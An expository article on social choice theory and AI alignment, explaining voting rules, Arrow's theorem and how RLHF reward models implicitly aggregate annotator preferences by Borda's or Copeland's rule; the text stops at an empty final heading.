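# Social choice theory and AI alignment: combining preferences across people and over time

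## Voting rules and training on human comparisons

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. It began in eighteenth-century France, where Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda disagreed about how to count votes. It took its modern form in 1951, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet five mild-looking conditions at once.

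Developers shape chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people, known as annotators, which of two answers is better, fit a scoring function to their choices, and train the model to earn high scores. Annotators often disagree, but the developers end up with a single model, so the procedure has to settle the disagreement somehow. It is therefore in effect a voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it as one.

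### Profiles and voting rules

A preference profile is the list of everyone's preferences at one moment. In the usual setup, each person ranks the alternatives from best to worst. The ranking must be complete, meaning the person can compare any two alternatives, and transitive, meaning whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A voting rule takes a profile and returns a group decision. Stanford University's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes a social welfare function, which returns a ranking of all the alternatives, from a social choice function, which returns only a winner.

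An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* shows that the choice of voting rule can change who wins. Twenty-one voters rank four candidates. Three voters rank them ABCD, five ACBD, seven BDCA and six CBDA.

If the candidate with the most first places wins, A wins with eight, even though the other thirteen voters all put A last. Condorcet proposed comparing the candidates two at a time by majority vote. C then beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. A candidate that beats every other candidate in this way is called a Condorcet winner.

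Borda proposed awarding points for position. With four candidates, a voter's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last none, and the candidate with the highest total wins. B wins under this rule. A third method, Copeland's rule, scores each candidate by the number of rivals it beats head to head, as defined in Shah and Micha's course slides. Copeland's rule always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one.

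| Candidate | First places | Borda points | Rivals beaten (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 44 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 38 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 1 |

The same 21 ballots elect A, B or C depending on the rule. Borda's and Copeland's rules disagree because Borda's takes margins into account and Copeland's doesn't. B loses to C by one vote and beats D by 21 to 0. Copeland's rule records these results as one loss and one win, while Borda's adds up the votes B receives across all its pairwise contests. Theorists still disagree about which rule's winner should be elected.

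A candidate's Borda score also equals the number of votes it collects across its head-to-head contests. B's 44 points are the 13, 10 and 21 votes it collects in its three contests, out of 63 cast. A randomly drawn voter therefore prefers B to a randomly drawn rival with probability 44/63, or about 70%. The probability for C is about 60%. Work on language models uses the Borda score as a probability because people can compare two answers but can't rank every answer a model might give.

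A Condorcet winner need not exist. Suppose one voter ranks three options ABC, a second BCA and a third CAB. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Borda and Copeland both return a three-way tie here.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles become more common as the number of voters and options grows if every possible preference profile is equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

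Everything so far uses ordinal information, which records who prefers what to what. Cardinal information also records by how much. Suppose five voters grade candidates from 0 to 4. Two strongly favour A over C, with grades of 4 against 1 and 4 against 2. The other three favour C by smaller margins on average, with grades of 3 against 2, 4 against 2, and 2 against 1. C wins the majority vote, but A wins under score voting, which elects the candidate with the highest average grade, by 2.6 to 2.4. Both results reflect the voters' preferences, but the second cannot be worked out from rankings alone.

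Averaging grades assumes that one person's 4 means the same as another's. Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless because nobody can say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference, so he built his theory on rankings alone. The economist Amartya Sen later concluded from Arrow's result that rankings contain too little information to judge what is good for a society, and that comparable measures of people's welfare are also needed.

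### Two impossibility theorems

Arrow did not study one voting rule at a time. He wrote down conditions that a rule might have to meet and asked which rules meet them. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, there are five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule must return a result for every possible profile of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result must itself be a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
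- Unanimity, also known as the weak Pareto condition: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking must put x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ordering of x and y may depend only on how each person orders x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there must be no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others want.

By Arrow's theorem, no social welfare function satisfies all five of Arrow's conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks three or more alternatives.

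Majority comparison meets every condition except social ordering, because it can produce cycles. Borda's rule meets every condition except independence. Suppose 15 voters rank four options. One voter ranks them yxzw, six rank them xzwy and eight rank them zxyw. Option z wins with 37 Borda points to 36 for x. Now the first voter switches to xywz. Every voter's preference between x and z is the same as before, but x now wins by 37 to 36 because the first voter has moved y and w between x and z.

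The theorem shows that every rule breaks at least one condition, but not how often this happens or how much harm it does. It also concerns rules that take rankings as input and produce a ranking, so its relevance to a training procedure depends on that procedure's inputs and required output.

Arrow arguably asked for too much. Bonanno notes in *Misrepresentation of Preferences* that a group voting to choose something needs only a winner, not a complete ranking. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved a second theorem that covers this case.

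The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that accept any combination of rankings and pick exactly one winner without using chance. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. If a strategyproof rule allows at least three alternatives to win, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins. The theorem requires three possible winners because nobody has a reason to lie in a simple majority vote between two options.

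Borda's rule is easy to exploit in this way. Suppose Alice ranks four options abcd, while Bob and Carol both rank them cbda. If all three vote honestly, c wins with 7 points to 6 for b. If Alice instead submits badc, moving b up to first place and c down to last, b wins by 7 to 6, which she prefers.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already produce sensible answers, usually because its developers trained it on a large body of text and then on examples of good replies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the steps that follow.

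Developers show an annotator a prompt $x$ and two candidate answers, and the annotator picks the better one. Repeating this many times produces a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of triples $(x, y^+, y^-)$, where $y^+$ is the chosen answer and $y^-$ is the rejected one.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a function $r_\theta(x,y)$ that gives each answer a score. It is typically a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. The annotators never supplied any scores, only choices, so the developers need an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one answer to another a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

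$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to pick either. The annotator has a 73% chance of picking the higher-scoring answer if it leads by 1 point, and an 88% chance if it leads by 2. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

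Fitting then means choosing the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-))\big)\Big)$$

Each comparison adds one term to the sum. The term is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and about 2.13 if it trails by 2 points. In the second case, the fitting procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the term.

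The last step trains the language model itself. Its policy $\pi$ is the set of probabilities that it gives to possible answers for each prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn a high score from the reward model, subject to a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \Big]$$

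The outer average runs over prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over the answers that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The penalty has weight $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty. Many papers use $\beta$ as the weight instead, which reverses this. The penalty is included because annotators compare only a tiny share of the answers a model could give, and the reward model's scores are least reliable for answers unlike any that they judged.

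If the training could reach the exact optimum, the resulting policy would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

so each answer starts from its old probability and gains or loses according to its score.

For example, suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, that the starting model gives them equal probability, and that 70% of annotators prefer the first. The loss is smallest when the score gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the first answer 70% of the time, matching the share of annotators who prefer it. With $\beta = 5$, it gives the first answer almost 99% of the time, although the share of annotators who prefer it is still 70%. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that strong optimisation can magnify a seemingly minor error in how the reward model combines people's views.

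Direct Preference Optimization, a widely used variant, trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

### Disagreement as noise

A natural interpretation of the Bradley–Terry model is that each answer has one true quality, which every annotator perceives with some random error, so close comparisons can go either way. Under this interpretation, annotators are interchangeable, and a 70–30 split reflects random errors in judging which answer is better. But the same split can also arise when 70% of people firmly prefer one answer and 30% just as firmly prefer the other. The loss above depends only on the totals, so the two situations produce identical scores.

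Disagreement between annotators is sometimes just noise, and Condorcet's jury theorem covers this case. If jurors judge a defendant's guilt independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. An annotator checking whether an answer gets a date right is in roughly the same position as such a juror. The comparison is much harder to make for an annotator judging whether an answer about abortion is fair, because there may be no fact for the votes to converge on. Halpern and colleagues report that RLHF has worked well on tasks where evaluators mostly agree, but that in many other settings people's ideas of correct behaviour vary with background and culture.

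When annotators' values differ, the score fitted to their comparisons is the result of a vote. Under ideal conditions, it ranks answers by Borda score. Many developers first replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's choice, and the ranking then follows Copeland's rule.

### How the two fields met

Proposals to build voting into AI systems predate chatbots, and *Social Choice for Moral AI*, a slide deck by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, quotes the early ones. In 2017 Conitzer and four co-authors suggested learning a model of each of several people's moral values and letting those models vote on what a machine should do. A year later Ritesh Noothigattu and co-authors turned the suggestion into a procedure, using self-driving cars as the test case. Each person compares a few dozen pairs of accident scenarios, and the system learns a model of each person's preferences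 and condenses these into one summary model. When a real dilemma comes up, the system uses the summary to work out how everybody would rank the options, then applies a voting rule. In 2019 Anson Kahng and co-authors named the approach "virtual democracy" because the learned models stand in for voters when there is no time to consult them.

All of these proposals assume that a designer must pick the voting rule, but RLHF spread through the industry without that step. A workshop in Berkeley in December 2023 brought the two communities together and led to a position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, in which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that RLHF on data from diverse people already aggregates their preferences, in an opaque and possibly flawed way. The twelve authors include the AI researcher Stuart Russell as well as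 philosophers and voting theorists.

The paper is mostly a list of decisions that developers had been making by default. One is what to count as the alternatives, which could be the two answers on an annotator's screen, every answer the model might give, or probability distributions over answers. Using distributions would allow a model to vary its reply to a controversial question instead of always taking the same position.

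Developers also have to decide whose feedback counts. They had mostly recruited people through crowdwork platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues suggest starting with the people the system affects, then either drawing a representative sample of them, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting them elect representatives or delegate their say.

The format of the feedback should also be natural to give, informative about what people value, and usable in training. Free-text comments meet the first two requirements, but they were not usable in training with the methods of 2024.

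The paper sketches concrete designs for combining the feedback, which is the decision closest to voting theory. In one, a jury of several annotators ranks the same set of answers, an explicit social welfare function merges their rankings, and only the merged ranking goes into the reward model. In another, developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, run it for a large sample that represents the affected population, and combine the predicted ratings by a stated formula. A more radical version skips fine-tuning. For each prompt, the system generates many candidate answers, simulates the population's vote on them, and returns the winner.

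Conitzer and colleagues expected such designs to make systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted, but their paper contains no experiments to test these predictions. Some of the questions they raise are not technical. Ordinary elections are anonymous, meaning that swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that this norm automatically applies to annotators, since some know more than others and some merely echo their neighbours. They also ask whether people who disagree deeply should have to share one model or whether each group should get its own.

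## What Arrow's theorem implies for a single shared model

If training on human comparisons is a vote, Arrow's theorem ought to limit what the training can achieve. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concluded from the theorem that no voting rule can align one model with everyone while respecting democratic norms. Mishra also concluded from Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights that no democratically trained model can respect every user's private ethical preferences.

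### The argument from Arrow's theorem

Mishra grants that the annotators are representative of the model's users, so biased recruitment is not the issue. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every annotator has a complete and transitive ranking of the model's possible outputs.
2. Training needs a rule that turns any set of such rankings into a collective preference.
3. The collective preference should be transitive, follow unanimous preferences, and order any two outputs only by how the annotators order those two.
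4. Under a democratic rule, no single annotator decides everything.
5. By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all these demands when there are three or more outputs.
6. So there is no unique voting rule for training a model while treating every annotator equally.

Step 6 doesn't follow from step 5. Mishra rightly notes that democracy requires votes of equal weight as well as the absence of a dictator. But Borda's and Copeland's rules meet both requirements. They violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, which has nothing to do with equality between people.

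The theory doesn't single out one rule. The 21 ballots in the earlier example elected A, B or C depending on the rule, even though all three rules count every voter equally.

Two companies could therefore hire annotators with identical preferences and end up with different models. Mishra recommends that developers state their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users. The example of the 21 ballots is enough to justify this recommendation, even without Arrow's theorem. Mishra notes that companies such as OpenAI were not stating their voting rule in 2023.

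### Individual rights and unanimity

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from the idea that some choices are a person's own business. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would like your walls white. Sen's condition of minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each have a pair of alternatives for which their own preference decides how society ranks them. No rule that accepts every preference profile can satisfy both minimal liberalism and unanimity.

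Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each person has the right to decide whether to read the book when the other isn't reading it, "nobody" ranks above "Prude" and "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", which completes a cycle. If their rights prevail, Lewd reads the book, though both would prefer that Prude read it.

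Mishra adapts this to three statements a model might make about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not fascist, or that the matter is complicated. Annotator A ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", while annotator B ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Respecting individual preferences is supposed to put "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated", and Mishra concludes that this clashes with unanimity.

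Sen's conflict does not arise in this example. The top-ranked answer is "not fascist", which is B's favourite, so there is no answer that both annotators prefer to it. The conflict would require B to rank "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" last, but in the example B strongly opposes calling the party fascist.

Sen's theorem is correct, but it may not apply to a shared model. The alternatives in a person's protected pair are supposed to differ only in something private to that person, and what one model tells everybody about a political party isn't private to anyone. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), an economics paper, makes a similar point about state surveillance, where minimal liberalism would give at least two individuals dictatorial power over some aspect of the policy.

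Some of what a model does is private, though. Mishra mentions a student who would rather not encounter racist language from a classroom assistant. A single model can often accommodate that, because it can respond differently to different users' instructions. Sen's conflict then arises only if people also care about what the model says to others. Suppose A and B each control a content filter. A wants both filters on and B wants both off, but each cares more about the other's filter than their own. If each sets their own, A's is on and B's is off, and both would prefer the reverse. One response is to accept such outcomes, applying unanimity to the decision about which settings people may control but not to the choices they then make.

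Sen's theorem shows that no rule can guarantee both rights and unanimity for every possible preference profile, but in many profiles the two don't conflict. The theorem therefore doesn't show Mishra's further claim that any system built with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension".

### How training differs from an election

Mishra's first premise, that annotators rank every output, is the furthest from practice. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares elections with RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks them all. A language model has an unlimited number of possible answers, and each annotator compares only a few of them. The annotators are also only a sample, not always a representative one, of the people whose preferences matter. Finally, an election only has to choose one or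 a few winners, whereas reward learning has to produce a function that can score answers nobody has seen.

Most of these differences don't get around Arrow's theorem. The theorem applies whenever there are at least three answers, so having more doesn't avoid it. Incomplete ballots don't avoid it either, because a rule that uses only some of each person's comparisons is still a voting rule. A reward model always produces a collective ranking, since numerical scores can't form a cycle, so it must break one of Arrow's other conditions. In the ideal case, where it ranks answers by Borda score, it breaks the independence condition.

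Dai and Fleisig don't discuss the most important difference, which is that training ultimately produces a policy that assigns probabilities to answers and so doesn't have to pick a winner. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model with desirable properties may not produce a policy that has them. More encouragingly, the reverse is also possible, because a policy can divide its probability among answers that no ranking could order without breaking one of Arrow's conditions.

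### Voting by sample

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies rules for collective decisions that use only a random sample of opinions. In its model, a population has preferences on a huge number of issues, and each item in the sample is one person's view on one issue. From the sample, the rule must choose a position on every issue, choosing only from a limited set of candidates, such as the policies that a given language model can learn.

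The results are favourable if every issue is a yes-or-no question. The rule picks whichever candidate agrees with the most sampled views. The danger is overfitting, where a candidate matches the sample well but not the population. A flexible set of candidates makes this more likely, and Qiu measures flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension $d$, the largest number of issues on which the candidates can produce every combination of yes and no. It is enough for the sample size $n$ to satisfy

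$$n \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\, d\left(\log d + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen candidate's rate of agreement with the population is then within $2\epsilon$ of the best available. Halving $\epsilon$ takes a little over four times as many samples.

Qiu treats the comparisons used in training as yes-or-no issues, which can hide a cycle. Suppose that two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A rule that decided each comparison separately would match two-thirds of all views. A reward model has to rank the three answers, so it can match at most two of the majorities and five-ninths of all views. The guarantee still holds, but the best available candidate matches fewer views.

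Qiu proves a version of Arrow's theorem for issues with three or more outcomes. In this version, unanimity and independence must hold with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows. Qiu adds a convergence condition, which requires the rule to settle on an order for any two outcomes unless the population is evenly split between them. Dictatorship is impossible because the rule's input doesn't identify whose views it contains. If the rule can produce every combination of rankings, it cannot satisfy unanimity, independence and convergence together.

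The proof turns the sample back into an election by dividing the population into an odd number of equal blocs and giving everyone in a bloc the same ranking. No two outcomes can tie, so convergence makes the rule's result certain in the limit. Each bloc then acts as one voter, and Arrow's theorem applies. The proof depends on the convergence condition, which excludes rules that keep randomising between outcomes when the population favours one of them.

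Real models can't produce every combination of rankings, because their answers to different prompts are linked. Qiu's second theorem covers this case. For a given issue, an arrow runs from outcome $u$ to outcome $v$ if swapping the two in every available result that ranks $v$ above $u$ gives another available result. If the arrows form a loop through three or more outcomes on even one issue, no rule can meet suitably adjusted versions of the three conditions.

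Qiu illustrates this with a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and prison for each of three defendants. Two are burglars, and the jury can't fairly punish the one who stole $5,000 more harshly than the one who stole $50,000. The third faces an unrelated fraud charge, so the jury can rank that defendant's outcomes in any order, and this one unconstrained issue is enough for the impossibility. The absence of loops doesn't guarantee that a good rule exists. Qiu shows only that one exists for some sets of candidates with a given loop-free pattern, and leaves the general question open. Qiu suggests that habits learned in pretraining link a language model's answers in this way, but doesn't measure how tightly.

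### What each way round the theorem costs

According to Conitzer and colleagues, theorists usually conclude from Arrow's theorem that independence is the condition to weaken if the inputs are rankings. The alternatives are rules that give power to a dictator, a ruling group or individuals with vetoes. When independence is weakened, the order of two answers can depend on which other answers are in the set. This is more worrying in training than in an election, because developers decide which answers to generate and compare, and so could change the result without changing anybody's preferences.

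**Measured utilities.** If people's utilities are on a common scale, averaging them meets all of Arrow's other conditions, and the comparison between two answers depends only on how much people value those two. Dai and Fleisig's model shows how this could work for answers nobody has rated. They describe an answer as a list of numerical features $a$ and person $i$'s preferences as a list of weights $\theta_i$, so that the answer's value to that person is $\langle\theta_i, a\rangle$, the sum of the features times the weights. Let the reward be $f(a) = \langle\bar\theta, a\rangle$, where $\bar\theta$ is the population's average weights. Then

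$$f(a) - f(a') = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\langle\theta_i,\, a-a'\rangle\big]$$

so if everyone values $a$ above $a'$ by more than some margin, the reward does too. Dai and Fleisig also use this average to define a version of Condorcet's majority condition, but an average is not a majority: a few people with strong preferences can outweigh many with weak ones.

Utilities are hard to obtain. Comparisons don't directly reveal them, and grades help only if one person's 4 means the same as another's. The philosopher Michael Morreau argues in *Grading in Groups* that combined grades can be reliable when everyone is known to use the same thresholds, but often aren't otherwise.

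**Restricted preferences.** The economist Duncan Black studied single-peaked preferences, where the options lie on a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite in either direction. Preferences over answers that range from cautious to blunt might be an example. With an odd number of such voters, majority comparisons never cycle. Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the three-voter cycle ABC, BCA, CAB can't be single-peaked. This is because nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle of three options last, but each option in the cycle is last for someone.

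For language models, the closest equivalent is to assume that every annotator's preferences are linear in a fixed set of features, as in Dai and Fleisig's model. But *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that reward learning can violate basic voting conditions even under that assumption.

Relying on cycles being rare is also risky. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the pool of annotators grows. This can't hold for every distribution of preferences. With three answers and all rankings equally likely, the probability levels off at about 9%, and with single-peaked preferences there are no cycles. A cycle somewhere is much more likely among thousands of answers, though an answer outside the cycle may still beat every answer in it.

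**Lotteries.** Brandl and Brandt proved in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) that Arrow's other conditions become compatible if the alternatives include lotteries and the collective preference need not be transitive. Only one rule then satisfies these conditions and treats everyone equally. Given two lotteries, it ranks higher the one whose randomly drawn outcome a random person is more likely to prefer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models by selecting a policy that is a maximal lottery, meaning that no other lottery beats it in this comparison.

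The result requires a strong assumption about how people feel about risk. Someone who ranks A over B over C must be indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, even if B is almost as good as A. If people instead weigh risks by expected utility, as economists usually assume, the result holds only when each person divides the options into two classes, good and bad. The rule is then approval voting, which picks the option that the most people approve of.

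### How much the theorems rule out

Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect method for turning arbitrary rankings into one collective ranking, but it still allows training a shared model in a way that gives everyone an equal say. Dai and Fleisig call it naive to infer from the theorem that democracy with direct public input is untenable. Sen's theorem adds a conflict between personal control and unanimity, which arises mainly where people care about what a model says to others.

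One model can't satisfy people who want incompatible things from it, which is clear without either theorem. Mishra proposes building a family of models, each aligned with a narrower group. Conitzer and colleagues see the appeal but point out that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that separate systems with different goals could come into conflict. Dai and Fleisig distinguish preferences that developers can personalise from judgments that must affect everyone. The right voting rule may also depend on the kind of decision. They cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued that Borda's rule often works well but that key normative decisions might call for majority rule.

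## The voting rule hidden in reward learning

Under ideal conditions, a reward model ranks answers by Borda score. A short proof shows this and also explains how an answer that wins every majority vote can lose in training.

### The theorem and its proof

Fix a prompt and a finite set of answers. Let $p(y,z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, so that $p(y,z)+p(z,y)=1$. Suppose that developers have unlimited data and so know these shares exactly, that every pair of answers counts equally, and that each answer's score $r(y)$ is free to take any value. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

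$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} p(y,z)\, \log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, and collecting the terms that contain $r(y)$ gives the first-order condition

$$\sum_{z\neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;=\; \sum_{z\neq y} p(y,z)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$, multiplied by the number of its rivals. The left-hand side is the fitted scores' prediction of that total. So the fit reproduces each answer's average win rate, even if it mispredicts individual contests.

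Now add one half to both sides. On the left, one half equals $\sigma(r(y)-r(y))$, so the sum can run over every answer, including $y$ itself. It becomes $F(r(y))$, where

$$F(t) = \sum_{z} \sigma\big(t-r(z)\big)$$

This function is the same for every answer and strictly increases with $t$, so one answer has a higher fitted score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

The proof holds even if annotators don't behave as the Bradley–Terry model describes, but it depends on the logistic function. With a different curve in place of $\sigma$, the first-order condition would generally weight the contests unequally, and the average win rates would no longer have to match.

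### A majority winner that loses

Suppose that 55 annotators rank three answers ABC and 45 rank them BCA. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so it is the Condorcet winner. Everyone prefers B to C. The Borda scores are 0.55 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C, so training favours B.

If C's score is set at 0, the fitted scores are about 0.99 for A and 1.52 for B. The table compares the shares these scores imply with the real shares.

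| Contest | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Share implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the first has the wrong winner. But A's two predicted shares average 55%, the same as its two real shares, and the predicted averages for B and C are also correct.

Without C, A wins with a Borda score of 0.55 to B's 0.45. Adding C, which everyone considers worse than B, puts B first. Arrow's theorem leads one to expect this violation of independence from Borda's rule.

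### From chess tournaments to chatbots

The mathematics is much older than language models. In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out how to estimate chess players' strengths from their results. He applied the method to the New York tournament of 1924, according to *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, as Newman (2022) recounts in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*.

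When every player meets every other equally often, the estimated strengths rank the players by games won. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this a familiar result. In voting, if we count each voter who ranks A above B as a game that A won against B, a candidate's total wins are its Borda points.

Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) made this connection in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*. Halpern and colleagues credit them with the version closest to the theorem above, and note that earlier versions assumed that the Bradley–Terry model generated the data. That assumption is hard to defend for ballots, because the model requires independent comparisons and, as *Fraction-like rates from preferential voting* (2010) points out, the comparisons in a ranked ballot aren't independent. But the 2010 paper also derives the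 same equations another way, by choosing strengths whose expected ranks match the candidates' average ranks.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed what the theorem means for RLHF. They define hidden context as any information that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. An annotator's identity is hidden context because developers pool everyone's comparisons anonymously. Momentary errors and differences in the criteria that annotators apply are hidden context too. A reward model that gives each answer one score has to combine comparisons made under different hidden contexts, and by the theorem it does so using Borda's rule.

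This does no harm when disagreement is just noise. Suppose each answer has an average utility, and hidden context adds an independent random error with the same distribution for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on that distribution, the fitted scores rank answers by average utility.

Their example of systematic disagreement is a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer to read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most users gain a little, but the students who need the grant may lose a lot.

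An answer's Borda score is its average percentile in the annotators' own rankings, so a student who badly needs an answer and a student who mildly likes it contribute the same amount if both rank it equally high. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think this is always bad, because a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also looked for effects of hidden context in language models, using a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that a reward model couldn't infer the criterion from the prompt. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a safety-trained model. The reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer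 higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained only on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%.

This shows that pooling two criteria can weaken a safety judgment. It doesn't test Borda's rule specifically, because many ways of averaging them would also give a figure in between.

As a remedy, they propose having the reward model estimate a distribution of scores for each answer, so that a wide distribution indicates disagreement. In one version, judging answers by the low end of the distribution instead of its mean cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, without making the reward model any worse at recognising helpful answers.

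### Reducing labels to the majority's choice

Halpern and colleagues report that prominent systems often use only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the rest as noise. This rounds every share above one half up to 1 and every share below it down to 0. The theorem still holds for the rounded shares, but an answer's average win rate is now the fraction of its rivals that it beats by majority vote, so training ranks answers by Copeland's rule.

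In the example, A now scores 1, B 0.5 and C 0, so A wins whether or not C is in the set. However, a 55–45 split and a unanimous preference produce identical labels. The loss also has no minimum at finite scores, because raising A's score always reduces the loss a little further. The final gaps between scores therefore depend on when training stops or on any penalty for large scores.

This equivalence with Copeland's rule assumes that developers know what the majority of all annotators would choose. When opinion is closely divided, the majority of a small panel often differs from the overall majority. If three randomly chosen annotators vote on each pair in the example, A beats B only 57% of the time, and B still has the highest average win rate. The panels would need at least 19 members for A to overtake B. With one annotator per pair, the labels average out to the original shares, and the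 rule is still Borda's.

Developers can use comparison data without adopting Borda's rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that the shares $p(y,z)$ are enough to compute either rule, so developers could estimate the shares first and choose the rule afterwards. But among rules that award fixed points for each position on a ballot, only Borda's can be computed from the shares alone. Counting first places, for instance, requires knowing each annotator's favourite.

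### From scores to probabilities

The ideal policy weights each answer's original probability by $\exp(\beta r)$, so ranking answers by the ratio $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ gives their Borda order, as Halpern and colleagues note. The Borda winner gets the largest proportional increase in probability, but it may not become the most likely answer.

Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability. With $\beta=2$, the trained model produces B 72% of the time, A 25% and C 3%. With $\beta=5$, it produces B 93% of the time. If the starting model instead produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, then with $\beta=2$ B rises to 26% and A falls to 73%. B overtakes A only under stronger optimisation, reaching 64% at $\beta=5$.

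The penalty for drifting from the starting model can hide which answer the voting rule selected. A developer who sees the model mostly answering A might conclude that the annotators' majority had prevailed, when A is ahead because earlier training made it more likely.

### Compromise or blandness

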